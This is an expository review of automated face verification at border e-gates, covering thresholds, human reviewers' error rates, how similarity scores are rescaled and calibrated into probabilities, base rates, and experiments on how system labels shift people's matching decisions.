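# Do numerical confidence scores help people judge automated face-matching decisions?

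## How automated face checks work and why people review them

Automated face verification uses software to check whether two face images, such as a live photo and a passport photo, show the same person. Many international airports use it at electronic passport gates, or e-gates. A traveller puts her passport on the reader, the gate copies the photo stored in the passport, and a camera takes a new picture of her face. Software compares the two images, and the gate opens if they are similar enough. Otherwise, she goes to a border officer, who compares her face with the photo and decides whether they match. Officers also monitor the gates and can overrule them.

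The software computes a similarity score, which measures how alike the two faces are, and uses it to decide whether they match. The officer's screen can show that score, a percentage derived from it, or only the word "match" or "mismatch". The question is whether officers judge better when they see the number. This matters most for travellers whom the software gets wrong, some of whom are hard for anyone to judge. *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* explains that modern passports are difficult to alter, so a person who wants to cross a border illegally may instead carry the genuine passport of someone who looks similar.

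### From two photographs to a decision

In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) describes how a verification system works. Grother works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs public tests of face recognition algorithms. The software first finds and aligns the face in each image. A neural network then turns each face into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, put the length of this list at 128 to 512 numbers in a typical system. Developers train the network to produce similar vectors for photos of the same person, even when the lighting or hairstyle differs, and dissimilar vectors for photos of different people. Another program compares the two vectors and returns the similarity score. This score is not a probability,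 and turning it into a percentage takes another step.

Finally, the system compares the score with a threshold. If the score is at or above the threshold, the system declares a match and admits the traveller. Otherwise, it declares a mismatch and refers her to an officer. The system's owner chooses the threshold as a matter of policy, because the faces themselves don't determine where it should be.

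The system can make two kinds of error. A false match occurs when images of two different people score at or above the threshold, so an impostor gets through the gate. A false non-match occurs when two images of the same person score below the threshold, so the gate rejects the passport's rightful holder. The false match rate is the share of mismatch pairs that the system accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of match pairs that it rejects.

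Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose a system scores pairs of images from 0 to 1, with the threshold set at 0.60. An impostor who resembles the passport holder scores 0.66 and is accepted. Raising the threshold to 0.70 would stop him, but it would also stop a genuine traveller who scores 0.63 with a photo taken nine years ago. No threshold can accept her and stop him, because he scored higher. Grother, Ngan and Watson, in *State of the Art in Biometrics*, describe this as a trade-off between security and convenience. Only a better algorithm or better photographs can lower both error rates at once.

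Border agencies prioritise security. Frontex, the European Union's border agency, requires automated gates to accept fewer than 0.1% of mismatch pairs and reject fewer than 5% of match pairs, according to Carragher and Hancock. A gate at those limits would send about 500 of every 10,000 genuine travellers to an officer and let through about one in every 1,000 impostors. If impostors are few, nearly everyone the gate refers to an officer is who they claim to be.

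The officer must therefore clear genuine travellers whom the gate has refused and notice the rare impostor whom it has accepted. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, cite inspection and press reports of British e-gates that rejected large numbers of genuine travellers, and of some that accepted men using women's passports. Officers are there because of mistakes like these, although the reports are old and the software has since changed.

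### How well people match unfamiliar faces

People are much worse at matching strangers' faces than at recognising friends and relatives, whom they identify very accurately even in bad photographs and after decades of ageing. Their accuracy with familiar faces may lead them to expect to do as well with strangers. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, give the average person's error rate with unfamiliar faces as 10% to 30%, depending on the test. One likely reason, discussed in *Face matching in a long task*, is that people viewing an unfamiliar face match the image rather than the person. Lighting, expression and angle can change the image a lot, and someone who has never met the person does not know which differences to ignore.

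Professionals also make errors when matching faces. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested staff of the Sydney passport office, who averaged more than eight years in the job. In the first test, students walked up to the desks of 30 officers, who had ten seconds to compare each student's face with a photo on a laptop. The officers wrongly rejected 6% of the valid photos and wrongly accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones.

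The conditions made the matching task easier. The photos were a few days old, and the researchers had to choose each "impostor" photo from a small and varied group of students, whereas a real impostor can search more widely for a lookalike.

Two years later the researchers gave passport officers and 38 university students the same pairs of photographs, some of them from current official documents. Together, the two groups judged 70.9% of match pairs and 89.4% of mismatch pairs correctly. There was no significant overall difference between the groups, although the officers took much longer over each pair. On a third test, the standard Glasgow Face Matching Test, officers averaged 79.2%, compared with a general-population norm of 81.3%. Length of service did not predict accuracy on any of the three tests. White and colleagues suggest that officers have little to learn from because they seldom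 find out whether a decision was right.

Accuracy varies greatly from person to person around these averages. Carragher and Hancock report that individual officers in this study were between 57% and 95% correct, where guessing would yield 50%. Whether a traveller gets a sound second opinion therefore depends heavily on which officer is on duty. It also depends somewhat on working conditions, since Fysh and Bindemann cite experiments in which accuracy on mismatch pairs fell over a long session and under time pressure.

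Using the software every day does not seem to fix the problem either. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, studied passport staff who check lists of similar-looking candidates that an algorithm has pulled from a database. They did no better than untrained students, with errors on about half the lists. That error rate does not apply to a passport gate, because picking one face from a list of lookalikes is harder than comparing a single pair. The lack of any benefit from daily practice does agree with the Sydney results.

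### What current algorithms get right and wrong

Algorithms now do much better than these figures. NIST measures them by fixing the false match rate at one in a million and counting how many match pairs they reject. Grother and colleagues show that for one American developer, Rank One Computing, that share fell from 28% in 2017 to under 0.2% in 2023. A buyer doesn't need the best product to get a low error rate. In March 2026, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported on a newcomer that ranked 112th on border photographs, in a test to which developers have submitted more than 350 algorithms. The newcomer rejected 1.08% of match pairs at the same false match rate.

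The algorithms make far fewer errors than the Sydney officers, whose error rates were 14% and 6%. The comparison is loose, because the photographs differed and White and colleagues chose impostors who resembled the applicants, but no plausible correction would close the gap. In a June 2026 talk, Grother called algorithms "far superior" to people at matching strangers' faces, especially when the person is tired, untrained, rushed or unfamiliar with the population. His data comparing people and algorithms directly come from a 2018 study of algorithms built between 2015 and 2017, and the software has improved a great deal since.

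What remains is a shorter and odder list of failures. Grother attributes the remaining false non-matches to very poor images, long gaps in time, childhood photographs and injury. False matches have other causes:

- Close relatives. Grother and colleagues show leading algorithms falsely matching relatives with scores that fewer than one in about two million ordinary mismatch pairs would reach.
- Morphs, single images blended from two faces. If a passport office accepts one as an applicant's photo, both people can use the passport, and Grother and colleagues report that every modern algorithm NIST had tested was vulnerable.
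- Very small or blurred images, which can produce high scores between strangers.
- Demographic differences. At one fixed threshold, a recent algorithm in Grother's talk falsely matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of young men from Eastern Europe, but about 1 in 1,550 from West Africa.

A human reviewer can help with some of these. Grother thinks people may still do better than software at telling twins and siblings apart, if the images are good, and at ruling out a match when a small feature, such as a mole or scar, appears in only one image. People can also catch obvious mismatches, such as the man with a woman's passport. Human review is less promising for morphs, because a good morph resembles both people whose faces were combined, so an officer who compares the live face with the photo will see a real resemblance.

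The case for human review is that people make different mistakes from the system, not that they are better at the task. A reviewer helps if they correct the system on the few pairs it gets wrong and accept its decisions on the many it gets right. A display is useful if it helps the reviewer tell these apart.

### Telling skill from leaning

The percentage of correct answers is a poor way to judge a reviewer or a display, because an officer who said "match" to everyone would be right about every genuine traveller but would never catch an impostor. Researchers therefore use two measures from signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their preference for one of the answers.

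Call it a hit when the reviewer answers "match" to a match pair, and a false alarm when he answers "match" to a mismatch pair. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well he tells the two kinds of pair apart. Criterion, written c, is his leaning towards one answer. With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a bell curve: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 is guessing. A negative c is a leaning towards "match", and a positive c a leaning towards "mismatch".

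| Who judged | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A (invented) | 84% | 16% | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| Reviewer B (invented) | 93% | 31% | 1.97 | −0.49 |
| Officers, live faces (White and colleagues) | 94% | 14% | 2.64 | −0.24 |
| Officers and students, photo pairs (White and colleagues) | 70.9% | 10.6% | 1.80 | +0.35 |
| Simulated system (Carragher and Hancock) | 97.6% | 2.4% | 3.96 | 0.00 |

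Reviewer B clears more genuine travellers than Reviewer A but also admits nearly twice as many impostors. The two are equally good at telling faces apart, but Reviewer B says "match" more readily. The officers' values are approximate because they are calculated from group averages, but they show a real change of leaning between the two tests. The officers leaned towards "match" with live faces and recent photographs. With older photographs, officers and students leaned towards "mismatch", perhaps, as White and colleagues suggest, because a photo resembles its owner less over the years but doesn't resemble anyone else more. The system in the last row made one error on 42 match pairs and one on 42 mismatch pairs.

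If a number on the screen makes officers say "match" more often for everyone, hits and false alarms both rise, and the officers' ability to tell matches from mismatches (d′) may not change. A study that counted only genuine travellers would include the rise in hits but not the rise in false alarms, so the display would look like a success.

### Trusting the gate too much or too little

A reviewer who sees the system's answer may accept a wrong decision, which is called overreliance, or overrule a correct one, which is called underuse. In an example of overreliance, a man presents his cousin's passport, the gate shows "match", and the officer waves him through, though he would have noticed that the ears were different if he had checked the photo on his own. In an example of underuse, the gate correctly matches a woman to a nine-year-old photo, but the officer sees a thinner face and shorter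 hair and holds her for questioning.

Calibrated trust means relying on the system when it is likely to be right and doubting it when it is likely to be wrong. An officer with calibrated trust accepts a match quickly when both images are sharp and recent, and looks again when the traveller has a twin or the passport photo shows a child.

Carragher and Hancock note that, in theory, a person and a system do best together when the person forms their own view, sees how strong the system's evidence is, and weighs the two by how reliable each has been. Officers are badly placed to do this. People's confidence in a single decision tracks its accuracy to some extent, but they have only moderate insight into how good they are at matching faces in general, and officers seldom find out on the job.

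When a system is very accurate, relying on it too little can do more harm than relying on it too much, because the person is wrong in most disagreements. Carragher and colleagues went back to 101 people who had matched faces with help from the simulated system in the table. Those who said they would choose a computer helper next time had improved by 12.9 percentage points with the system's help, compared with 5.6 points for those who preferred a human helper. The researchers asked about this preference only after the task, so a good experience with the system may have led people to prefer a computer, rather than the preference leading them to benefit more from the system. More trust alone is not a solution, because an officer who accepted every answer would be exactly as accurate as the gate and would catch none of its errors.

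To calibrate their trust, reviewers need some sign of which decisions to doubt. The label "match" doesn't give them one, because it is the same whether a pair scored just above the threshold or far above it. The main argument for showing the similarity score is that it differs between those two pairs. But officers can use that difference only if they know the threshold and what counts as a wide margin above it.

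## What the percentage on the screen means

A number on the officer's screen can help only if she knows what it measures. Suppose the gate refers a traveller to her and the display reads "90%". At least four different quantities could produce that figure:

- A rescaled similarity score. The developer has stretched the software's raw score to run from 0 to 100, and this pair of faces lands at 90. How often such pairs turn out to be matches is unknown.
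- A match probability. Of all the pairs that receive this figure, 90% show the same person.
- Certainty in the decision. The system has declared a match or a mismatch, and the score lies far from the threshold on that side.
- Stated accuracy. The system judges 90% of all pairs correctly, and the figure is the same for every traveller.

An officer who confuses the probability of a match with certainty in the decision can reach the wrong conclusion. If the screen shows "mismatch" and 90%, the officer has a reason to overrule the gate if the number is the match probability, but a reason to hold the traveller if it is certainty in the decision. Labelling the number "confidence" doesn't make its meaning clear either. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision software outside face matching, lists three formulas that such systems use to calculate "confidence". When there are two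 possible answers and the favoured one has a probability of 90%, the formulas give 90%, 80% and 53%.

A system's stated accuracy can't help an officer choose between two travellers, because the figure is the same for both. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) told participants that the system was 95% accurate in one block of face pairs and 70% accurate in another. The same algorithm actually made all the predictions, and it was right about 93% of the time. To prevent misreading, the researchers explained to participants that the stated figure described the system overall.

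A correct accuracy figure can hide a much higher error rate on match pairs. Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2022), in *Confidence-Calibrated Face and Kinship Verification*, tested a system on a collection with about 800 mismatch pairs for every match pair. At a strict threshold, it judged 99.94% of pairs correctly but rejected 6% of the match pairs. A program that always answered "mismatch" would have been 99.88% accurate.

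### Stretching the scale

Raw similarity scores are awkward to show people because they can be high for both right and wrong matches. In an experiment on recognising people by their bodies, *TransFIRA+* (2026) reports an average raw similarity of 0.97 across comparisons with the right person and with the most similar wrong person. An officer shown such scores would see about 97% nearly every time. *TransFIRA+* used a curve to spread the scores between 0 and 1, which brought the average to 0.50. The curve was meant to weight images, not to estimate probabilities, even though the new scores look like probabilities.

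Face-matching researchers have rescaled scores too, and have made different choices. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, used a research system whose scores ran from −0.1 to 1, with a match declared above 0.30. They thought that a threshold of 0.50 would be easier to understand, so they stretched the two halves of the scale separately:

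above the threshold: shown score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (raw − 0.3) / 0.7

below the threshold: shown score = 0.5 × (raw + 0.1) / 0.4

A raw score of 0.35 becomes about 0.54, and a raw score of 0.25 becomes about 0.44. Both raw scores are 0.05 from the threshold, but after rescaling the mismatch looks further from it than the match does, because the range of raw scores below the threshold was smaller and had to be stretched more. The researchers did explain the range and the threshold to participants at the start.

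Participants could still have mistaken the score for a probability. The algorithm judged all 160 pairs in this test correctly, so every pair above 0.50 was a match, and a pair shown at 0.54 was as safe to accept as one shown at 0.95.

Kokje and colleagues started from a dissimilarity score, which their software reported as a "distance" between 0 and 1. They turned it round and showed it as a percentage:

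shown similarity = 100 × (1 − distance)

A distance of 0.75 appears as 25% similar. The software declared a mismatch at any distance above 0.40, so the cut-off corresponded to 60% similar. A pair at a distance of 0.42 would appear as 58% similar, next to the label "mismatch". There is no mention in the published procedure of telling participants where the cut-off was.

The only useful information in the 58% on that screen is that the pair just missed the cut-off, and someone who doesn't know the cut-off can't see that. They would naturally guess that 50% is the middle, so 58% would look like mild support for a match and the label would seem to contradict it. They might decide that the software is unreliable and ignore it, or read 58% as the chance that the faces match and overrule the label.

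The cut-off also depends on the software. Knoche and Rigoll (2023), in *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification*, mention a face-matching model with a distance threshold of about 0.2, which would be a cut-off of 80% on the display that Kokje and colleagues used. If an agency switched to this model without telling its officers, "70% similar" would change from a match to a mismatch, but the screen would look the same.

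### Distance from the threshold

A display can avoid the problem of the hidden threshold by showing how far a pair's score is from it. The reasoning is that a system is more likely to be wrong about pairs that score close to the threshold. The results of Kokje and colleagues support this, because most of their algorithm's errors had similarity scores near the threshold.

Xu and colleagues turn the idea into a formula. With a similarity score s between −1 and 1 and a threshold t,

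if the system declares a match: certainty = ½ + ½ × (s − t) / (1 − t)

if the system declares a mismatch: certainty = ½ + ½ × (t − s) / (1 + t)

Certainty is 50% at the threshold and rises to 100% at either end of the scale. For matches, this is the same rescaling that Mueller and colleagues applied to their scores. One system could label the result "similarity" and another could label the same number "confidence".

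To see how much depends on the choice of display, take one pair with a similarity of 0.58 and a threshold of 0.60:

| Display | What the officer sees |
|---|---|
| Similarity as a percentage | 58% |
| Scale from 0 to 1, stretched so that the threshold is at 50% | 48% |
| Certainty in the "mismatch" decision (Xu and colleagues) | 51% |
| Stated accuracy, using the algorithm of Kokje and colleagues | 93% |

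The table omits the match probability because the score and the threshold alone aren't enough to calculate it. That probability depends on how often pairs with this score have turned out to be matches.

Certainty, as the formula defines it, is not a reliable guide to a model's accuracy. Xu and colleagues computed it for four models on a standard set of face photographs. The best model was right on 99.55% of pairs, with an average certainty of 70.65%. The worst was right on 93.57%, making about 14 times as many errors, but its average certainty was slightly higher, at 70.89%. The formula gives low values because real scores fall in a small part of the range from −1 to 1, and few are near the ends.

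In *Stating Comparison Score Uncertainty and Verification Decision Confidence Towards Transparent Face Recognition*, Huber, Terhörst and colleagues (2022) warn that distance from the threshold may be a poor guide to certainty when an agency sets a strict threshold to keep impostors out. If match and mismatch pairs are equally common at a score of 0.50 and the agency sets its threshold at 0.60, a traveller who scores 0.55 is labelled a "mismatch", although most pairs with her score are matches. The formula shows a certainty just above 50% for a decision that is more likely to be wrong than right.

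### How a score becomes a probability

To turn a score into a probability, someone has to check it against pairs whose true answers are known. The process is called calibration. Salvador, Cairns and colleagues (2021), in *FairCal*, give the formal definition. Write Y = 1 if a pair shows the same person, and let C be the system's output. The output is calibrated if, for every value c,

P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c

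where the pairs come from a specified population. Collect all the pairs with an output of 0.9, and 90% of them should be match pairs.

Methods differ in detail, but the main steps are the same. Knoche and Rigoll describe a simple version, shown here with invented numbers:

1. Run the software on pairs with known answers, say 1,000 match pairs and 1,000 mismatch pairs.
2. Divide the scores into narrow bands and count the pairs in each. Knoche and Rigoll use 400 bands. Suppose that 10 match pairs and 90 mismatch pairs score between 0.50 and 0.52. Match pairs then make up 10% of that band.
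3. Fit a smooth curve through these shares. Some bands contain few pairs, so the raw shares jump up and down. Knoche and Rigoll use an S-shaped curve, p = L / (1 + e^(−k(d − d₀))) + b, where d is the distance between the faces. The fitting procedure chooses the curve's midpoint d₀, steepness k, height L and floor b. Any value below 0 or above 1 becomes 0 or 1.
4. Look up each new pair on the curve. The result, p, is its match probability. If the system labels the pair a mismatch, the probability that this decision is right is 1 − p, which is 90% for a pair in the example band.
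5. Test the curve on pairs that played no part in fitting it.

Xu and colleagues use a method called angular scaling calibration, which has only two adjustable numbers. Cosine similarity, the usual similarity score, measures the angle between the two face vectors. Their method multiplies that angle by one number, adds the other, and converts the result back into a similarity. They choose the two numbers so that match pairs land as close as possible to 1 and mismatch pairs as close as possible to −1. The threshold moves with the scores, so the method changes the certainty attached to each decision without changing the decision itself.

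The researchers measured the result by grouping decisions with similar certainty, finding the gap between average certainty and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps. For the best model, the average gap fell from 28.48 percentage points to 0.78, and average certainty rose from 70.65% to 98.79%. Two older calibration methods, tried on the same model, left average gaps of 1.22 and 0.16 points. Calibrating the system at all matters much more than which of these methods is used.

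The improvement also held when the method was fitted on one collection of face photographs and tested on another, with a gap of 1.17 points, compared with 28.71 without calibration. The method did less well on the harder task of judging from photographs whether two people are related, where the gap was about 5 points after a similar change of data.

A small average gap between certainty and accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because a very accurate system makes mostly easy decisions and these dominate the average. An officer needs the percentage to be right for the few borderline pairs. Xu and colleagues' plots show that certainty also tracks accuracy at lower levels, but those levels contain far fewer pairs.

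Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that a system can tell matches from mismatches, however much data is used to calibrate it. If half the pairs in a test were matches, a system that gave every pair 50% would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Fitting one rising curve to all the scores doesn't make a system any better at telling matches from mismatches, because it keeps the pairs in the same order.

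### When the same score means different things

Using one curve for everybody assumes that a score of 0.60 is equally good evidence for every pair of faces. This is doubtful, because the demographic figures from Grother's talk show that the algorithm falsely matched young men from West Africa about 15 times as often as those from Eastern Europe. If it correctly matches photos of the same person equally often in both groups, a "match" is about 15 times weaker as evidence when the travellers are from the West African group.

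Salvador and colleagues therefore want a 90% score to be right 90% of the time within each demographic group, not just overall. Their method, FairCal, works without demographic labels. It sorts face vectors into 100 clusters of similar faces and fits a separate calibration curve for each cluster. If the two photographs fall into different clusters, it averages the two curves, giving more weight to the one fitted on more pairs.

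The researchers tested FairCal on about 23,500 pairs of photographs from four groups, labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. With a single curve for everyone, the average calibration error within groups was 6.37, where 0 is perfect. FairCal reduced it to 1.37. Separate curves based on the true group labels reduced it to 1.18, so FairCal's clusters gave most of the improvement that the labels did. With a more accurate face model and a different set of photographs, the error started at 2.57 and fell only to 2.49. Better software seems to reduce this problem, though it doesn't eliminate it.

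*Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (Brown and Russell, 2026) replaces the clusters with a continuous adjustment. The method uses the similarity score and the midpoint of the two face vectors, which indicates what sort of faces the system is comparing. The paper shows that, with one older face model, a single curve overstated the match probability for Asian pairs and understated it for Caucasian pairs. An officer using that curve would trust the system too much when checking Asian travellers and too little when checking Caucasian travellers.

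The new method is not clearly better than FairCal. Brown and Russell compared the share of same-person pairs each method accepted when it wrongly accepted one in 1,000 different-person pairs. On one test set with one face model, FairCal accepted 65.9%, the best version of the new method 64.9%, and unadjusted scores 61.7%. With another model on the same set, FairCal accepted 71.8% and the new method 72.4%. These figures measure how well the system separates the two kinds of pair, not whether its percentages are accurate. Brown and Russell note that their approach can't guarantee calibration within every group when it learns from a limited set of examples.

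Salvador and colleagues point out that if the same percentage means different things for different ethnic groups, people who know this may start to take ethnicity into account when they read it. Calibrating the score within each group removes that reason to consider ethnicity, but it doesn't make the system fair in every respect. A system calibrated this way can't also have equal false match rates and equal false non-match rates across groups, except under very strict conditions, such as when it is perfect.

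Poor photograph quality causes a similar problem. Two very blurred faces can look alike to the software because neither contains much detail. Xu and colleagues warn that such a pair may get a high similarity score and, with it, a high certainty. A curve fitted to scores alone can't correct this, because it gives a blurred pair and a sharp pair the same certainty whenever their scores are equal.

Huber and colleagues measure how stable each score is. They run each photograph through the network 100 times, switching off a different random part of the network each time. The more the resulting vectors vary, the less stable the network's representation of the face is, and the more uncertain the score based on it. They combine the variation from both photographs into an uncertainty for the score, then combine that with the score's distance from the threshold to get a confidence in the decision.

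The researchers tested the measure by discarding the least confident decisions and checking whether the system made fewer errors on the rest. They set the threshold at Frontex's limit for false matches. On photographs with ordinary variation in age, pose and quality, the new measure was slightly better at identifying errors than distance from the threshold. Its advantage was larger on a set that included artificially degraded photographs. The measure ranks decisions more usefully, but it isn't calibrated, so a value of 0.95 doesn't mean that 95% of such decisions are right.

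Xu and colleagues combined the two approaches. They lowered the calibrated certainty for pairs with more uncertainty than average and raised it for pairs with less. In one test, the average calibration gap grew from 0.45 to 1.36 points, but discarding low-certainty decisions removed errors faster. That tradeoff is probably a good one for an officer deciding which travellers to check again.

### When impostors are rare

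Even a well-calibrated percentage can be badly wrong at a checkpoint, because it depends on how common impostors were in the calibration data. The band of scores in the example above contained 90 mismatch pairs and 10 match pairs, so the system can correctly show "90% sure these are different people" as long as half of all pairs are mismatches. At a border, nearly everyone is who they claim to be, so the same percentage can greatly overstate the chance of a mismatch.

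The way to carry the evidence from one setting to another is to separate it from the base rate, which here means the share of travellers who are impostors. Forensic scientists do this with a likelihood ratio. *3D Face Reconstruction* (2023), a review of forensic uses of face images, describes it as an accepted way to state the weight of a face comparison. For evidence that two people are different, it is

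likelihood ratio = share of mismatch pairs with this score / share of match pairs with this score

In the example, 90 of 1,000 mismatch pairs (9%) and 10 of 1,000 match pairs (1%) fell into the band. The likelihood ratio is therefore 9, which means that an impostor is nine times as likely as a genuine traveller to get this score. Bayes' rule then gives

odds of an impostor after seeing the score = odds before × likelihood ratio

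If half of all travellers are impostors, the odds that a given traveller is one start at 1:1, and multiplying by 9 raises them to 9:1, or 90%. If one in ten is an impostor, the odds rise from 1:9 to 9:9, or 50%. If one in a thousand is, they rise from 1:999 to 9:999, or about 0.9%.

Counting people gives the same answer. Out of 100,000 travellers:

| Impostors | Impostors with this score (9%) | Genuine travellers with this score (1%) | Chance that a traveller with this score is an impostor |
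|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (half) | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 10,000 (one in ten) | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 100 (one in a thousand) | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |

The software and the faces are the same in every row. In the last row, an officer who believed the 90% and detained everyone with that score would hold 999 genuine travellers and nine impostors. At that base rate, a display calibrated on equal numbers of genuine travellers and impostors would have to read 99.9% for a traveller to have an even chance of being an impostor.

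The displayed percentage is too low for matches, whereas it is too high for mismatches. If the same display reads "90% sure this is the same person" and one traveller in a thousand is an impostor, the true figure is about 99.99%. Both errors arise when the display is calibrated on equal numbers of impostors and genuine travellers, and both push officers towards stopping genuine travellers.

The base rate varies widely between research data sets. Of the two that Salvador and colleagues used, one has one mismatch pair for every match pair and the other has three. One that Xu and colleagues used has about 800. If a score is nine times as common among match pairs as among mismatch pairs, a curve calibrated on these data sets would give it a match probability of 90%, 75% or 1%, respectively. An officer therefore needs to know which base rate the percentages assume, and a supplier who says only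 that they are "calibrated" hasn't provided it.

An officer can also easily choose the wrong base rate. If one traveller in a thousand is an impostor, a gate at Frontex's limits would refer about 5,000 genuine travellers and 100 impostors out of every 100,000 people, so about 2% of the people referred to the officer would be impostors. But because the gate used the similarity score to decide whom to refer, an officer who starts from 2% and then applies the likelihood ratio for the same score counts part of the evidence twice. The calculation has to start from the rate among all travellers, which in this example is one in a thousand.

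One solution is to report the likelihood ratio and let whoever knows the base rate apply it. Speaker recognition, which compares voices, has moved in this direction. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013) records that NIST asked for likelihood ratios in its 2012 evaluation and, for the first time, did not require a yes-or-no decision. A bank and a border post can use the same likelihood ratio but would set different thresholds.

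However, the share of mismatched pairs that reach a given score applies only to comparisons like those in the test data. A share measured on randomly chosen strangers is wrong for a border, where impostors may be lookalikes. Lookalikes get high scores more often than random strangers do, so a high score is then weaker evidence of a match than that share implies.

### What has to accompany the number

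An officer can interpret a score if she also has its scale, its threshold, the kind of photographs and people behind the calibration, the base rate, and the quality of the two images. Put together for a traveller in the example band, the information might read:

"The similarity score is 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1. The gate accepts scores of 0.60 and above. In tests on passport photographs at this airport, an impostor was nine times as likely as a genuine traveller to score in this range. We estimate that one traveller in a thousand is an impostor, so about 99 in 100 people with this score are genuine. Both images are sharp, and the passport photograph is nine years old."

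Different people hold these facts. The developer knows the scale, and the agency chose the threshold. The test results have to come from photographs like those taken at the gate, and they go out of date when the agency changes its cameras or software. Salvador and colleagues expect that substantially different images would need a new calibration, and they describe calibration for images unlike any in the data as an open problem. The base rate is the least certain of these facts, because an agency can't count the impostors it has missed. To reflect this uncertainty, a display would have to give a range, or show how the answer changes between one impostor in a thousand and one in ten thousand.

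Officers can't read a paragraph of explanation for every traveller, but most of the explanation stays the same. An agency can teach officers the scale, the test results and the base rate in training, and mark the threshold permanently on the display. Image quality changes with every pair, so it has to appear beside each score. As *3D Face Reconstruction* notes for forensic work, that means checking both images, since a sharp picture from the gate's camera can't make up for a poor one in the passport.

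## Match labels alone, and the first test of adding a score

Several experiments have shown people a face pair with a label such as "match", but no confidence score, and measured how their answers changed. These results give a baseline for judging what a score adds.

### How a label changes a person's answer

Fysh and Bindemann ran three experiments, each with 30 students. Every student judged 210 pairs of photos, each a studio portrait and a student ID photo, and only 15 pairs were mismatches. A coloured label beside the faces read "same", "different" or "unresolved". It was right for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and unresolved for 20%. The researchers assigned the labels without using a real algorithm, and rotated them so that different students saw the same pair with a right, a wrong or an unresolved label.

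In the first experiment, the researchers told students to ignore the labels. In the second, they said that most labels were right but some were wrong, and asked students to check each pair carefully. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Instruction | Type of pair | Right label | Unresolved | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Match | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Mismatch | 69% | 63% | 61% |
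| Check the labels | Match | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check the labels | Mismatch | 70% | 69% | 48% |

Students couldn't ignore the labels, and the labels had a larger effect when students checked them. They did worst on mismatch pairs labelled "same", which is what an officer sees when a gate accepts an impostor. Students caught 48% of these, against 69% when the label was "unresolved". They also overruled 15% of the correct labels on match pairs and 30% of those on mismatch pairs, so they weren't simply copying the labels.

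The third experiment first built up students' trust in the labels. For the first 70 pairs, students learned after each answer whether they had been right, and no wrong label appeared until the last 70. In those last 70, accuracy was 25 percentage points lower with wrong labels than with right ones for match pairs, and 39 points lower for mismatch pairs. The 39-point figure is uncertain because each student saw only one wrongly labelled mismatch pair, for a total of 30 judgements.

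Fysh and Bindemann suggested that labels might draw attention away from the faces. If so, people should become worse at telling matching pairs from mismatched ones. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested this with 376 volunteers in Maryland. They excluded 33 who misjudged pairs of celebrities, and the rest rated 12 difficult pairs on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" the faces were the same person to "absolutely certain" they were different people. Some volunteers saw no labels. For the others, each pair was labelled "same" half the time and "different" half the time, so the labels gave no information about the correct answer.

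| Label | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels changed the criterion but had no reliable effect on sensitivity. Volunteers who read "same" were more likely to answer "same", whether or not the faces matched. Sensitivity was slightly lower with that label, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. This doesn't prove that sensitivity was unchanged, but a large loss of attention to the faces looks unlikely.

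Howard and colleagues also told some volunteers that the labels came from a computer and others that they came from a person. The labels had almost the same effect in both groups. Yet when asked beforehand, 18% of the volunteers questioned about other people said they didn't trust them to identify someone, compared with 8% of those questioned about computers. People's stated trust in a source may therefore be a poor guide to how much it influences them.

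Fysh and Bindemann's results fit the same explanation if we group the pairs by label rather than by whether the label was correct. In their second experiment, students who saw "same" answered "same" to 85% of match pairs and 52% of mismatch pairs, which gives a d′ of about 0.99. Students who saw "different" answered "same" to 66% and 30%, a d′ of about 0.94. Sensitivity was nearly equal, but the criterion differed by about 0.6.

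A label that only shifts the criterion can still make people more accurate if it is usually right, because it pushes them towards "same" on most match pairs and "different" on most mismatch pairs. If every label in that experiment had been right, and students had responded to them all as they did to the correct ones, they would have answered "same" to 85% of match pairs and 30% of mismatch pairs, giving a d′ of 1.56, compared with 1.14 for the unresolved pairs. Howard and colleagues' labels couldn't produce this gain because half of them were wrong.

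### Short looks and hard pairs

Border officers often have only seconds to look at a traveller. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people 78 difficult pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. After the faces disappeared, participants gave a first answer and said whether it was a guess, probable or definite. They then saw a label from a simulated system and gave a final answer. The researchers had correctly told them that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

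The labels raised average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. The gain was largest after the shortest look, when accuracy rose from about 63% to 78%. After ten seconds, it rose from about 68% to 80%. An earlier version of the experiment, with easier pairs, had shown the same pattern but no statistically significant effect. Hua and colleagues thought the participants in that version had done too well on their own to leave much room for improvement.

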